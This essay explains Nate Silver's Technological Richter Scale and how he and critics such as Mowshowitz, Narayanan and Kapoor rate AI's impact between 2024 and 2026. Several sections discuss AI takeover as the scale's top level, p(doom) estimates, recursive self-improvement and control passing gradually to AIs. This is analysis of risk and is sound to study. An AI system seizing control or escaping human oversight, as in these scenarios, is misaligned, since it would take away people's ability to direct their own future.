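# Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale and the Impact of AI

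## What the scale measures and how its ten levels are defined

The Technological Richter Scale (TRS) rates how much a technology changes society, for good or ill, from 1 to 10. The American statistician Nate Silver proposed it in his August 2024 book *On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything*. He named it after the Richter scale for earthquakes, and it is likewise roughly logarithmic, so each level has about ten times the impact of the one below. Post-it notes are a 6, the internet is an 8 and the printing press is a 9.

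Silver founded the election-forecasting website FiveThirtyEight and now writes a newsletter, Silver Bulletin. His book *On the Edge* is about people who take calculated risks, a culture he calls "the River" and contrasts with "the Village", his name for the liberal establishment in universities, the media and government. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about the book, the first half covers gambling and poker. The second half covers effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and calculation), threats to human survival, and AI. About four fifths of the way through the book, Silver uses the scale to set out how large the effects of AI might be.

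### The ten levels

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quoted Silver's definitions at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. A condensed version follows.

| Level | What puts a technology there | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea that is barely an idea yet | A passing thought in the shower |
| 2 | An idea someone carries out but never spreads | A slightly better way to brine a chicken, known only to one family |
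| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or a prototype |
| 4 | An invention somebody pays for | A product on sale, or intellectual property with a buyer |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters within its category | Cool Ranch Doritos; the leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Disruption within one field and some effects beyond it; on the short list for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0); the microwave oven; the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
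| 7 | One of the leading inventions of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (a low 7); social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disruptive throughout society | Automobiles; electricity; the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time, which changed the course of history for good | Fire; the wheel; agriculture; the printing press; nuclear weapons |
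| 10 | The start of a new epoch, for the planet as well as for humanity | AI taking the dominant position on Earth from humans; other forms of technological singularity |

The computer scientist Ray Kurzweil popularised the term "technological singularity" for a hypothesised period of extremely rapid progress, usually driven by AI that improves itself. Silver explains level 10 using the Holocene, the geological epoch of roughly the past twelve thousand years. He describes it as the time when humans became the dominant species and began to reshape the Earth with their technologies, although geologists date it from the warming at the end of the last ice age. The example is also slightly inconsistent with the rest of the list, since agriculture did much of that early reshaping and Silver rates it a 9.

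Levels 1 to 5 of the scale depend on how far an idea has progressed from conception to the market. Levels 6 to 8 depend on how an invention ranks among those of its year, decade or century, and levels 9 and 10 on its place in history as a whole. The podcaster Sam W. Harris expanded Silver's idea into an "Innovation Richter Scale". In Harris's *Innovations have huge impacts on humanity. But which ideas matter the most?*, the top five levels are named the innovation of the year, the decade, the century and the era, and then the "species epoch".

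A thought in the shower, at the bottom of the scale, has no effect on society, so it is hard to see what a tenfold increase from there could mean. The tenfold steps start to make sense at about level 4, where an invention has a buyer. Mowshowitz wondered whether Silver should compress the lower levels to make more room at the top.

Decimals place a technology within a level, and even small differences between ratings imply large differences in impact. On a tenfold scale, a gap of *d* levels means a ratio of 10 to the power *d* in impact. The VCR, at 6.85, therefore had about seven times the impact of the Post-it note, at 6.0. If "toward the lower end of the 7s" means 7.2, credit cards had about sixteen times the impact of the Post-it note and a little more than twice that of the VCR. Mowshowitz thought this rating was too low for credit cards, at least if debit cards count too, because easy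 payment matters so much to an economy. He would accept a 7 but found an 8 plausible.

### How far the earthquake analogy holds

Like the Richter scale, Silver's scale rises tenfold with each level. Magnitude 6 earthquakes are about ten times as common as magnitude 7s, and Silver expects inventions to become rarer at about the same rate.

His account of the tenfold step mixes up two quantities. Silver writes that the physicist Charles Richter created the scale in 1935 to measure the energy that earthquakes release, and that a magnitude 7 is ten times more powerful than a 6. The US Geological Survey, in USGS's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*, gives the tenfold figure for the amplitude of the waves on a seismograph, the instrument that records ground motion. The energy goes up about 32 times. The larger number follows from the formula that seismologists now use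 for most earthquakes:

magnitude = 2/3 × (log₁₀ of the seismic moment − 9.1)

The seismic moment is the rigidity of the rock times the area of the fault that slipped times the distance it moved. When the magnitude rises by 1, the base-10 logarithm of the moment rises by 1.5, so the moment grows by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. A rise of three points, say from 6 to 9, multiplies the amplitude by 1,000 and the energy by nearly 32,000.

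The slip does no harm to the TRS as a definition, because Silver can stipulate a factor of ten. But it matters when each level has ten times the impact of the one below and also occurs a tenth as often. If a level 9 has a thousand times the impact of a level 6 but occurs a thousandth as often, then over a long enough period all the 6s together change society as much as all the 9s. With earthquakes, each magnitude has 32 times the energy of the one below and a tenth of the frequency, so it releases about three times as much energy in total. USGS notes that the many small and moderate earthquakes release far less energy than a single great one. Anyone who thinks a handful of inventions account for most of technology's effect on history should therefore want a step larger than ten.

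More fundamentally, an earthquake's magnitude comes from an instrument, while the TRS has no instrument and no stated unit. Silver does not specify whether impact means money, hours saved, lives lengthened or shortened, or political power won and lost, so a rating is a judgement. The TRS is more like another seismological measure, intensity. USGS describes intensity as traditionally a subjective measure that seismologists drew from people's reports of shaking and damage, at one time through postal questionnaires. Unlike magnitude, intensity varies with the observer's location within the same earthquake.

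The same invention can be a 9 in one place and something less in another. In the comments on *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* at LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, one reader remarked that Asia had printing for a thousand years with minimal cultural effect. That probably understates the effect of printing in China, but the general point stands. A single number has to average over places, and Silver gives no rule for the averaging.

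It is also not always clear what counts as one technology. Cool Ranch Doritos are a single product, but electricity includes generators, wires, motors, lamps and a century of appliances. Wider categories get higher ratings, as with Mowshowitz's debit cards. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), there is no clear evidence or consensus that any single technology has ever brought about radical social change on its own. Such changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies, perhaps together with other social factors. If so, the 9s on Silver's list may be labels for whole clusters, which would put a single device at a disadvantage when compared with one of them.

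### How many 9s there should be

Silver's claim about rarity is the part of the scale closest to being testable. His wording suggests about one level 6 a year, one level 7 a decade and one level 8 a century. If the pattern continues, a level 9 comes once a millennium and a level 10 once every ten thousand years. Farming began roughly twelve thousand years ago, so there should have been about twelve level 9s and one level 10 since then.

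Silver says you can count the 9s "on one or two hands", which means ten at most. An average of one a millennium would give about twelve since farming began, which is a good fit for a scale this rough. If 9s arrived at random at that rate, there would be ten or fewer about a third of the time. Excluding fire, which is far older than farming, Silver names only four, and there would be four or fewer less than 1% of the time. But he offers these only as examples, and one could easily argue for adding writing or the steam engine.

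The timing of these inventions fits less well than their total number. About 6,500 years separate agriculture from the wheel, and about 5,000 separate the wheel from the European printing press, but nuclear weapons came only 500 years after that. The level 8 examples are even closer together, since automobiles, electric power and the internet all date from the last 150 years. Few people could name even 60 level 8 inventions, though a rate of one per century implies about 120 since farming began.

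Invention may really have sped up, in which case a fixed rate per century is the wrong model and the scale's periods describe only recent history. Or it may only seem to have sped up because people forget older inventions. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber listed historical revolutions in which each interval was about half the length of the one before. He then suggested that this pattern might be an illusion, because individuals and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, making important events always seem to accelerate towards the present. Seismologists can check such an impression against decades of instrument records, but nobody has a comparable catalogue of inventions.

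The rule that each level is ten times rarer than the one below it fails at the bottom of the scale. If there is one level 6 invention a year, the rule implies a thousand level 3s a year. But a patent is enough for a level 3, and the US patent office alone grants more than 300,000 patents a year. The rule is at best a rough guide for the upper levels.

### Nuclear weapons, and impact without a plus or minus sign

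The scale rates the size of a technology's impact, not whether that impact is good. Harris titles a segment of his episode "Ranking Magnitude not Morality", and nuclear weapons illustrate the distinction. Silver calls them an odd case and concedes that their effect on daily life is not obvious to someone living in a superpower under its own nuclear umbrella, though a person in Ukraine might feel differently. He still rates them a 9 on the basis of expected value, because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity.

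An expected value is the sum of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. On a scale where each level is ten times the one below, a 10% chance of a level 10 event has the same expected value as a certain level 9 event, and a 1% chance has the same expected value as a certain level 8 event. So if nuclear weapons are rated 9 only because of the danger of a level 10 catastrophe, the rating implies a probability of around 10%. That figure is an inference from the arithmetic, not Silver's estimate. If human extinction deserves more than the minimum score for level 10, a smaller probability would produce the same rating.

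The sum also has to add up the size of the effects, whether they are good or bad. In ordinary expected-value reasoning, benefits offset harms, so a technology with even odds of enormous benefit and catastrophe might score near zero, but it would score near the top of the TRS.

Silver rates the wheel and the printing press on their past effects but nuclear weapons largely on their possible effects, which seems a more serious oddity. A defender could answer that deterrence has shaped world politics for decades. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay doubted this, at least for recent times, and asked whether any conflict of the past quarter century would have gone differently if aliens had disabled all nuclear weapons on 1 January 2000. If not, the rating of 9 depends on the Cold War and on a catastrophe that has not happened, and two people who agree about every past event could still rate the weapons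 several levels apart.

### Blockchain against the microwave oven

Silver's most disputed rating is for the blockchain, a ledger that many computers share without a central authority and the basis of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. He puts it in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz disagreed about blockchain and ran polls comparing it with various level 6 technologies. It lost so heavily that he moved it down to "at best a low 6". The microwave then lost just as clearly to real 7s, which suggests that Silver's rating for it is about right. In another comparison, electricity easily beat the internet, automobiles and air conditioning, though Silver puts electricity, the internet and automobiles all at 8.

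Polls like these are decent evidence of which technologies mattered more, but they provide little evidence of how much more. A lopsided vote shows that people agree on which technology mattered more, not that it mattered ten times more. Another commenter on the essay suggested a leaderboard based on Elo, the system chess federations use to turn wins and losses into ratings. This would rank inventions much more finely than Silver's scale does, but it would have the same problem, because the gaps between ratings would reflect how far voters agree.

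Mowshowitz also compared the microwave and cryptocurrencies by monetary value. He used Anthropic's AI model Claude to estimate that microwaves had saved people time worth $4.5 trillion, and he thought other benefits would make the total several times larger. Cryptocurrencies had a total market value of about $2 trillion, which he considered inflated because many coins are hard to sell and perhaps a fifth of all Bitcoin is lost. At face value, the microwave's figure is 2.25 times as large, which puts it about a third of a level higher on the scale. If its total benefits were four times the $4.5 trillion, the gap would be nearly a whole level.

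This evidence is weaker than the polls because it relies on a chatbot's estimate and compares decades of accumulated benefit with a market price, which reflects what buyers hope a coin will fetch later. One commenter defending blockchain argued that such a ledger is useless until nearly everyone who matters economically can use it cheaply, but very useful after that. The commenter added that people who create information seldom capture its value. This may turn out to be right about blockchain's future impact, but the microwave seems to have had more impact so far.

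Silver himself later called crypto at least an order of magnitude less important than AI, in January 2025. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or one level on this scale. If AI is a high 7, say 7.8, then crypto is at most 6.8, about level with the VCR and below the book's rating in the 7s. If AI is a low 8, say 8.2, crypto can be as high as 7.2, next to credit cards, which is still consistent with the book's rating. Mowshowitz's low 6 would require a larger gap. With crypto at 6.2, AI would be 40 to 100 times as important at those two AI ratings. These comparisons assume that Silver meant AI's impact to date. If he meant what AI might become, a 9 or more, crypto could be an 8, and his remark would not help decide whether blockchain belongs in the 7s.

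## Where Silver places AI, from the book to late 2026

Silver rated AI most clearly in *On the Edge*, published in August 2024, and in a January 2025 newsletter post, where he put even a disappointing future for AI at around level 8. Since then he has mostly described AI's prospects in words or percentages. Some of these statements convert easily into levels because he compares AI with technologies he has already rated, but others don't imply a level.

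### The book's chart and scenarios

In the book, Silver charted what AI might do at each of the upper levels, splitting the outcomes between good and bad. Mowshowitz reproduced the chart in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The best outcomes are on the left, and a line marks the threshold that AI had already passed. The line was probably around level 7 or a little below, since Mowshowitz wanted to move it up while granting that AI had not yet had as much impact as the technologies already rated 7.

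At level 10, Silver considered good and bad outcomes about equally likely, and mild ones unlikely. His chart also showed enough bad outcomes at lower levels that Mowshowitz thought it too pessimistic at levels 7 and 8.

The even odds apply only if AI reaches level 10. Someone who thinks level 10 is nearly impossible could accept the 50/50 split and still have a p(doom) close to zero. A p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys civilisation or causes a comparable catastrophe. The split is also a judgement based on almost no data. Silver can test his election models against decades of results, but for level 10 he has only one precedent, the Holocene, which went well for humans and badly for many other species.

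One future Silver sketched in the book is "Hyper-Commodified Casino Capitalism". Life becomes more like a casino, more gamified and monitored, and the gap widens between people who can play the odds and everyone else. By the definitions of the levels, this looks like an 8, since it would disrupt all of society but leave at least some humans in charge. It could be a 9 if the change proved permanent. The scenario also helps explain why the chart has bad outcomes below level 10, because AI can do a lot of harm in it without taking control from anyone.

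An AI takeover, the book's example of a 10, belongs on the bad side for most people. The good side would presumably be another form of technological singularity, in which machines make humanity far richer and healthier while remaining under human control.

### January 2025: a floor near level 8

Silver published "It's time to come to grips with AI" on 27 January 2025, arguing mainly with people on the left who dismissed AI as a chatbot that makes things up. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, a conversation with the technology journalist Jasmine Sun, Silver (2026) recalled giving them two reasons to take AI seriously: AI tools were already doing interesting and useful things, and a technology likely to create hugely powerful companies was an opening for the left's arguments about oligarchy.

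In the post, Silver rated even a bearish case for AI as a high 7 or a low 8, somewhere between social media and the internet. If that means 7.8 to 8.2, the top of the range represents about two and a half times the impact of the bottom. The rating must refer to AI's eventual effect, since hardly anyone in early 2025 would have said that AI had already changed society as much as the car.

Silver's middle case was that AI would matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution. He does not list the Industrial Revolution among the scale's examples, and it was a cluster of inventions rather than a single one, but it clearly changed the course of history, which fits the definition of a 9. The middle case would then have about ten times the impact of the bearish case.

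This is a bold middle case by the scale's standards. If level 9 inventions come about once a millennium, the chance of one in any given century is a little under 10%, and nuclear weapons arrived only eighty years ago. Silver must therefore be relying on what he knows about AI, or on a belief that invention has sped up, rather than on how rare 9s are.

The post also has a two-by-two matrix of views on AI, based on whether it will be transformative and whether its effects will be good or bad. The labs pitch AI as transformative and good. People who fear extinction agree that it will be transformative but expect it to be bad. The critics Silver was addressing thought that AI was not transformative but was still bad, because of its effects on the environment or on inequality. The remaining position, that AI is just a handy tool, gets less attention than the others, though it probably describes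 the way many people use it.

The matrix is a coarser version of the book's chart, with two boxes in place of the levels, and it is easier to argue with. An argument that AI is bad is not evidence that it is unimportant. But "transformative" needs a cut-off. If the cut-off is 8, part of Silver's bearish case already counts as transformative, while if it is 9, AI could have more impact than the internet did and still count as "not transformative".

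### What a p(doom) of 5 to 10 percent implies

Silver described his p(doom) in the January post as in line with an expert consensus of 5 to 10 percent. Together with the book's chart, this gives a rough answer to a question that the chart alone leaves open, which is how likely he thinks level 10 is. The calculation below is an inference from the two sources, and Silver does not make it himself. Suppose that catastrophe happens only at level 10:

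p(doom) = chance of level 10 × chance of catastrophe at level 10

If AI at level 10 has even odds of causing doom, a p(doom) of 5% implies a 10% chance of reaching that level, and a p(doom) of 10% implies a 20% chance. At a rate of one every ten thousand years, the chance of a level 10 technology is about 1% per century, so Silver seems to think AI has at least ten times the usual chance of producing one.

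The answer is sensitive to both assumptions. A bad result at level 10 might not be a catastrophe, for example if humans lost control of most things but survived in reasonable comfort. If only half of the bad results are catastrophes, the chance of catastrophe at level 10 is one in four and the implied chance of level 10 doubles. Catastrophe might also come from a level 9 technology, such as an AI that helps terrorists start a pandemic but never takes over. If AI had a 30% chance of ending up at level 9 and one in ten of those cases were catastrophic, level 9 would contribute three percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and the implied chance of level 10 would be lower.

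| Assumption | Chance of level 10 if p(doom) is 5% | Chance of level 10 if p(doom) is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe only at level 10, at even odds | 10% | 20% |
| Only half of the bad results at level 10 are catastrophes | 20% | 40% |
| Even odds at level 10, plus three points of risk from level 9 | 4% | 14% |

The plausible range is wide, from about 4% to 40%. But under all of these assumptions, Silver thinks AI will more likely than not stop short of level 10.

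The 10 to 20 percent figure is also awkward for his ratings because, by the standard he applies to nuclear weapons, it already places AI with the printing press, whatever AI has done so far. His 9 for nuclear weapons rests on expected value. If AI has a 10% chance of being a 10 and is otherwise an 8, the same reasoning gives it a rating of just over 9.0. With a 20% chance, the rating is about 9.3.

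### 2025: poker and longer timelines

Silver lowered his expectations for AI slightly during 2025. In March, he was impressed by how much language models helped him build a college basketball forecast. In May, he tried ChatGPT at poker and found it comically bad, which led him to discount an extremely fast takeoff, meaning a sudden jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thought AI would be "spiky" in the near term, strong at some tasks and weak at others.

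Silver acknowledged that one game is weak evidence about a whole technology, and he is an unusually demanding judge of poker. But he thought the failure might generalise, and he explained why to the economist Tyler Cowen that July in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies* (2025). A maths problem doesn't change while you solve it, but poker players adapt, so a good player has to notice opponents' habits and exploit them within seconds. Silver thought forecasting world events was more like poker, and he stuck to his earlier estimate that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. Cowen expected it to take one or two years.

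Silver told Cowen that AI had progressed over the previous year at about the 40th percentile of what he would have expected, or slightly below the median. That would hardly change a rating on so coarse a scale. His view of the top of the scale had changed more. He was less convinced than before that there would be an intelligence explosion, and he saw a big gap between AI that can do most desk jobs and either superintelligence or AI that can also do physical work. AI that could do most desk jobs would be at least an 8 and perhaps a 9, but superintelligence is the usual route to a 10, so a wide gap between them makes it more plausible that AI will stop in between.

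Cowen made a good point in reply: AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, when a year earlier it could not reliably count the r's in "strawberry". Silver suspected that the labs had been teaching to the test and that the answers might be somewhere in the training data. That suspicion looks weaker now. By the time he spoke to Sun in 2026, AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an open problem about polynomials dating from 1939. The answer could not have been in the training data because nobody had found it before.

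In another 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, Silver gave his most complete set of probabilities. He put a 25% chance on AI that "just blows our socks off" fairly soon, and another 25% on AI that does so over one to three decades. He gave the remaining 50% to AI that is more important than the internet or the automobile but does not fundamentally reshape how people deal with one another across a broad range of fields.

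Silver never mentioned the scale in the interview, but his comparison implies a rating. The internet and the automobile are both 8s, so a technology more important than either is at least a solid 8 and probably a high one. This was the less dramatic half of his forecast, and it is slightly above the high 7 or low 8 he gave as a bearish case in January. The two ratings are consistent, because a bearish case is meant to be worse than most of the possibilities. Together, they suggest that his central estimate for AI in 2025 was around the border between 8 and 9.

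The 50% chance that AI "blows our socks off" is harder to place on the scale. If that phrase always meant level 10, the book's even odds of doom at that level would imply a p(doom) of around 25%, far above the 5 to 10 percent in the January post. The numbers are more consistent if most of the 50% is level 9. For instance, a 10 to 20 percent chance of level 10 would leave 30 to 40 points for level 9. Silver may also have changed his mind about the odds, or not been thinking about the chart when he gave the three round numbers on a podcast.

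Part of his caution in that interview was about politics, which he considered one of the fields most resistant to AI. He doubted that AI would become super-persuasive. A campaign can use it to find the fundraising email that gets the most replies, but once people have seen the same email 50 or 100 times, they start to ignore or resent it, and the advantage disappears. This argument is fair for a single repeated message but weaker for a system that keeps writing new ones.

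In *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review*, Silver (2025) conceded that the January post might now read as slightly too confident because his timelines had lengthened a little. But he did not withdraw its main claim, and wrote that even at the 10th percentile of reasonable expectations, AI would affect society far more than the word "chatbot" suggests. A longer timeline delays AI's impact but does not necessarily reduce it, so his rating could stay the same.

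### 2026: politics and the race to superintelligence

In early 2026 Silver published "The singularity won't be gentle", a title that echoes "The Gentle Singularity", a 2025 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Silver had rated the singularity a 10 in his book, but he declined to rate it in the new piece. He predicted instead that AI would have large political effects.

He developed the point with Sun that summer when they discussed *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI improves itself and overtakes humans within a few years. Silver had spoken to its authors and thought they played down politics far too much. He argued that if machines replaced all human labour quickly, politics could not carry on as normal. There might be literal revolutions, as there were in America and France around the time of the Industrial Revolution. Or the forecast might describe a politically impossible world,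 in which case it probably had something wrong with it, such as a bottleneck that nobody anticipated. He said he didn't know which.

These two answers have opposite implications for AI's rating on the scale, because revolutions would add to its impact while a political bottleneck would limit it. They also make his middle case from January 2025, a second Industrial Revolution, look less comfortable than "middle" suggests, since it might bring a second age of revolutions.

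By then, some evidence suggested that AI was becoming a political issue. About 70% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities, and searches for the term were about 3.5 times their 2025 level. But after ten days of reporting in Wisconsin and Michigan, Sun found that few voters ranked AI or data centres among their top issues unless someone wanted to build a data centre nearby. Silver called public feeling about AI negative but fairly weak, and still taking shape. This was far short of a revolution, but AI had not yet replaced all human labour.

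By now Silver relied on AI every day. He had spent about 700 hours since March on his politics and sports models, using Claude and ChatGPT as coding assistants, and estimated that they made the work about 30% faster. He had also begun to see flashes of initiative from OpenAI's model Sol, which could take a short prompt and correctly run a series of regressions on its own. But he was still waiting for breakthroughs that ordinary people would notice, such as new drugs and inventions. He accepted that AI could solve problems worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, but said that most people don't care about that. The complaint is reasonable because the scale measures how much a technology changes society, and even a historic proof can leave daily life unchanged.

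Silver disagreed most sharply with the labs over whether the risk is worth taking. He described their proposal as a gamble with a 10% chance of destroying everything of value and a 90% chance of a utopia in which nobody has to work. He said he didn't want that utopia. He liked things as they were, with ChatGPT there to take an error log at two in the morning so he could get to bed sooner.

This can be consistent with his book, which largely defends people who take bets with a positive expected value. At 90–10, the gamble has a positive expected value only if the gain from utopia is more than a ninth of the loss from a catastrophe, and it doesn't for someone who sees little gain in utopia. The odds also look worse on Silver's own chart. The labs are aiming at superintelligence, which would be a level 10, and he gave even odds at that level, so the gain would have to be at least as large as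 the loss. Sun also objected that, whatever the expected value, the labs are placing the bet on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it.

By the autumn he was more alarmed. On 24 November 2026 he published "AI is moving way too fast". Silver (2026) shared a passage from it and said the newsletter did not mince words. He called the situation "increasingly unhinged". It seemed insane to him that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs were racing towards "recursive superintelligence", meaning superintelligent AI that builds its own successors, without a confident plan to control it.

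Silver gives no rating or probability in the passage. AI of that kind would be a 10 on his scale, so he was taking level 10 seriously as something the labs might reach. This was a change of emphasis from sixteen months earlier, when he expressed doubts about an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that he had raised his estimate. Even with a 10% chance of level 10, the book's even odds of catastrophe at that level would make the overall chance of catastrophe 5%, which could be reason enough to want the labs to slow down.

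## Whether AI could stop at level 8 or 9

Silver's numbers imply that AI will probably stop short of level 10. Mowshowitz finds that hard to believe. He argued in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (2024) that AI was already certain to reach an 8, that it could hardly stay at a 9, and that a 10 would probably go badly for humans.

### Mowshowitz's argument, premise by premise

Mowshowitz's first premise sets a minimum for AI's impact. He considered a scenario in which progress stalls, GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, turns out little better than GPT-4, and people spend years getting the most out of what they have. He called this outcome "only internet big" and thought that even in this scenario an 8.0 was already "baked in". He was also confident that costs would fall at least tenfold and that developers would build better software around the models. With those gains, he estimated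 about 8.5, roughly three times the impact of an 8.0.

Many of his readers disagreed. He asked on Twitter how advanced models would have to become before AI was at least as big as the internet, and only 45% of respondents thought GPT-5-level models would be enough. People who follow an AI writer presumably take AI more seriously than most, so the poll is decent evidence that even people who followed AI closely disputed his floor in 2024. It can't show who was right or why respondents disagreed with him. They could have thought the models too weak or society too slow to use them.

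The second premise is that any substantial advance beyond GPT-5-level models takes AI at least into the 9s. Mowshowitz considers this obvious and says little to defend it. This is a weakness, because the rating depends on what society does with AI, and a better model directly changes only what AI can do.

Third, he thinks AI would not stay at 9 for long, because AI that capable would either be superintelligent or be able to help build a superintelligence, which would make it a 10. He suggested it might deserve an 11, because it would change the destiny of the universe and not just the Earth. He tried to picture AI stuck at 9 and found that it "does not compute". None of Silver's other 9s led quickly to a 10, but technologies like the printing press can't design better versions of themselves. His argument relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself.

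The fourth premise is that a 10 probably ends badly. Mowshowitz expects competition to push people and companies to hand more and more decisions to AIs, because anyone who refuses loses out to those who don't. Control then passes to the AIs even if each of them does what its owner wants. In every future he can imagine where humans survive a 10, at least one thing goes much better than he expects, and usually several do. Much of his remaining hope is that he has made a mistake somewhere.

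He therefore thinks the even odds on Silver's chart are too optimistic at level 10, but he finds the chart too pessimistic at lower levels. If AI stays at level 8, he puts the chance of an extremely good outcome above 70%. At level 7, he would be more than 90% sure of a substantially good one. He roughly keeps Silver's spread of outcomes at level 9.

A commenter on the essay replied that the same starting point, humans with very capable and obedient AIs, could just as easily lead to abundance. People would have a vast supply of cheap intellectual labour and could use some of it to deal with the competitive pressures Mowshowitz fears. The commenter saw no strong default in either direction, which seems a fairer summary of what anyone knows about level 10 and is close to Silver's 50/50.

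The case for catastrophe needs only the other three premises, not the floor at level 8. The probabilities of those three multiply, so a person who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, ends up with a 51% chance of disaster. At 60% each, the chance falls to 22%.

### The case for a long stay near level 8

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, rather than something like a separate species. A normal technology can still have a large impact, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They don't use Silver's scale, but he rates both electricity and the internet at 8, so it is reasonable to infer a rating near 8 for AI from their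 comparison.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI changes society in stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People then have to learn to use the products, and finally organisations, professions and laws have to adapt. Progress in the lab does little to speed up the later stages. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

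They also distinguish between having access to AI and using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by AI's standards, and the use of thinking models jumped when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, so one product change removed much of the barrier. Still, in November 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, described people as taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

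Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, so their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They told readers that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. This directly challenges Mowshowitz's second premise, because it allows for far better models without a quick move to level 9. It also makes the thesis hard to test, since most AI news is about models.

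They argue that AI could redesign itself many times without becoming superintelligent, because the bottlenecks are outside the system, in data, institutions and the physical world. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, defended the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity.

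In the same talk, Narayanan called AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is Silver's middle case and looks more like a 9. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already complained that the future he describes is nothing like the internet. In an interview, Narayanan had imagined chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI, and AI automating large parts of many occupations. The post pointed out that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and that it isn't clear where they would go next. One reply suggested that many narrow tools could do all this without anything close to human-level general intelligence. Either way, a rating near 8 fits the next decade or two of Narayanan's forecast better than its end point. He and Kapoor do not claim that progress stops there, and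 say they don't know what comes afterwards.

Both camps are skeptical of a compromise between their views. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their view with that of *AI 2027* risks incoherence, and that if their view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole. Mowshowitz can't picture AI staying at level 9. But a slow industrial revolution with people still in charge is a fairly clear picture of that, and Narayanan's keynote comes close to describing it.

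### Longer tasks and their effect on society

The evidence since 2024 is much stronger on what AI can do than on what it has done to society. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the longest measured horizon in January 2026 at about five hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that models were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot had shown the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the November update, which added much longer tasks, some capabilities were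 still growing exponentially.

Estimates for long tasks are noisy. Cotra, who works at METR, noted that its 12-hour estimate for one model early in the year had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the old test contained few very long tasks. But the trend is clearly upward, and models can now complete much longer tasks than GPT-5 could.

A doubling every four months is an eightfold increase in a year. If AI's impact grew as fast as its time horizon, AI would climb about 0.9 of a level on the TRS every year. A technology at 7 in late 2024 would be at about 8.8 by now, but daily life has changed far less than that.

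The tests are part of the explanation. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers a computer can check. Also, few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised.

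The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, expects such gaps to close because companies can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and then train AI on the recordings. On this view, the entire dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a human can. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that even a fully capable system still has to get past regulators, liability lawyers and sceptical staff. They are probably right in the short run. Over a longer period, theahura's point gets stronger, because people do much of the work of adapting to a technology, and AI that can do everything people do could take on that work too.

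Employment is closer to what the TRS is meant to rate, but it is harder to interpret. Hiring can slow for many reasons, so attributing missing jobs to AI requires an estimate of how many there would have been without it. Narayanan argued in his keynote that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. If AI eliminated 1% of American jobs, or about 1.6 million, the loss would easily meet the definition of a 7, a measurable effect on everyday life, but it would not yet be disruption throughout society.

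The finding most relevant to Mowshowitz's third premise comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to AI research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

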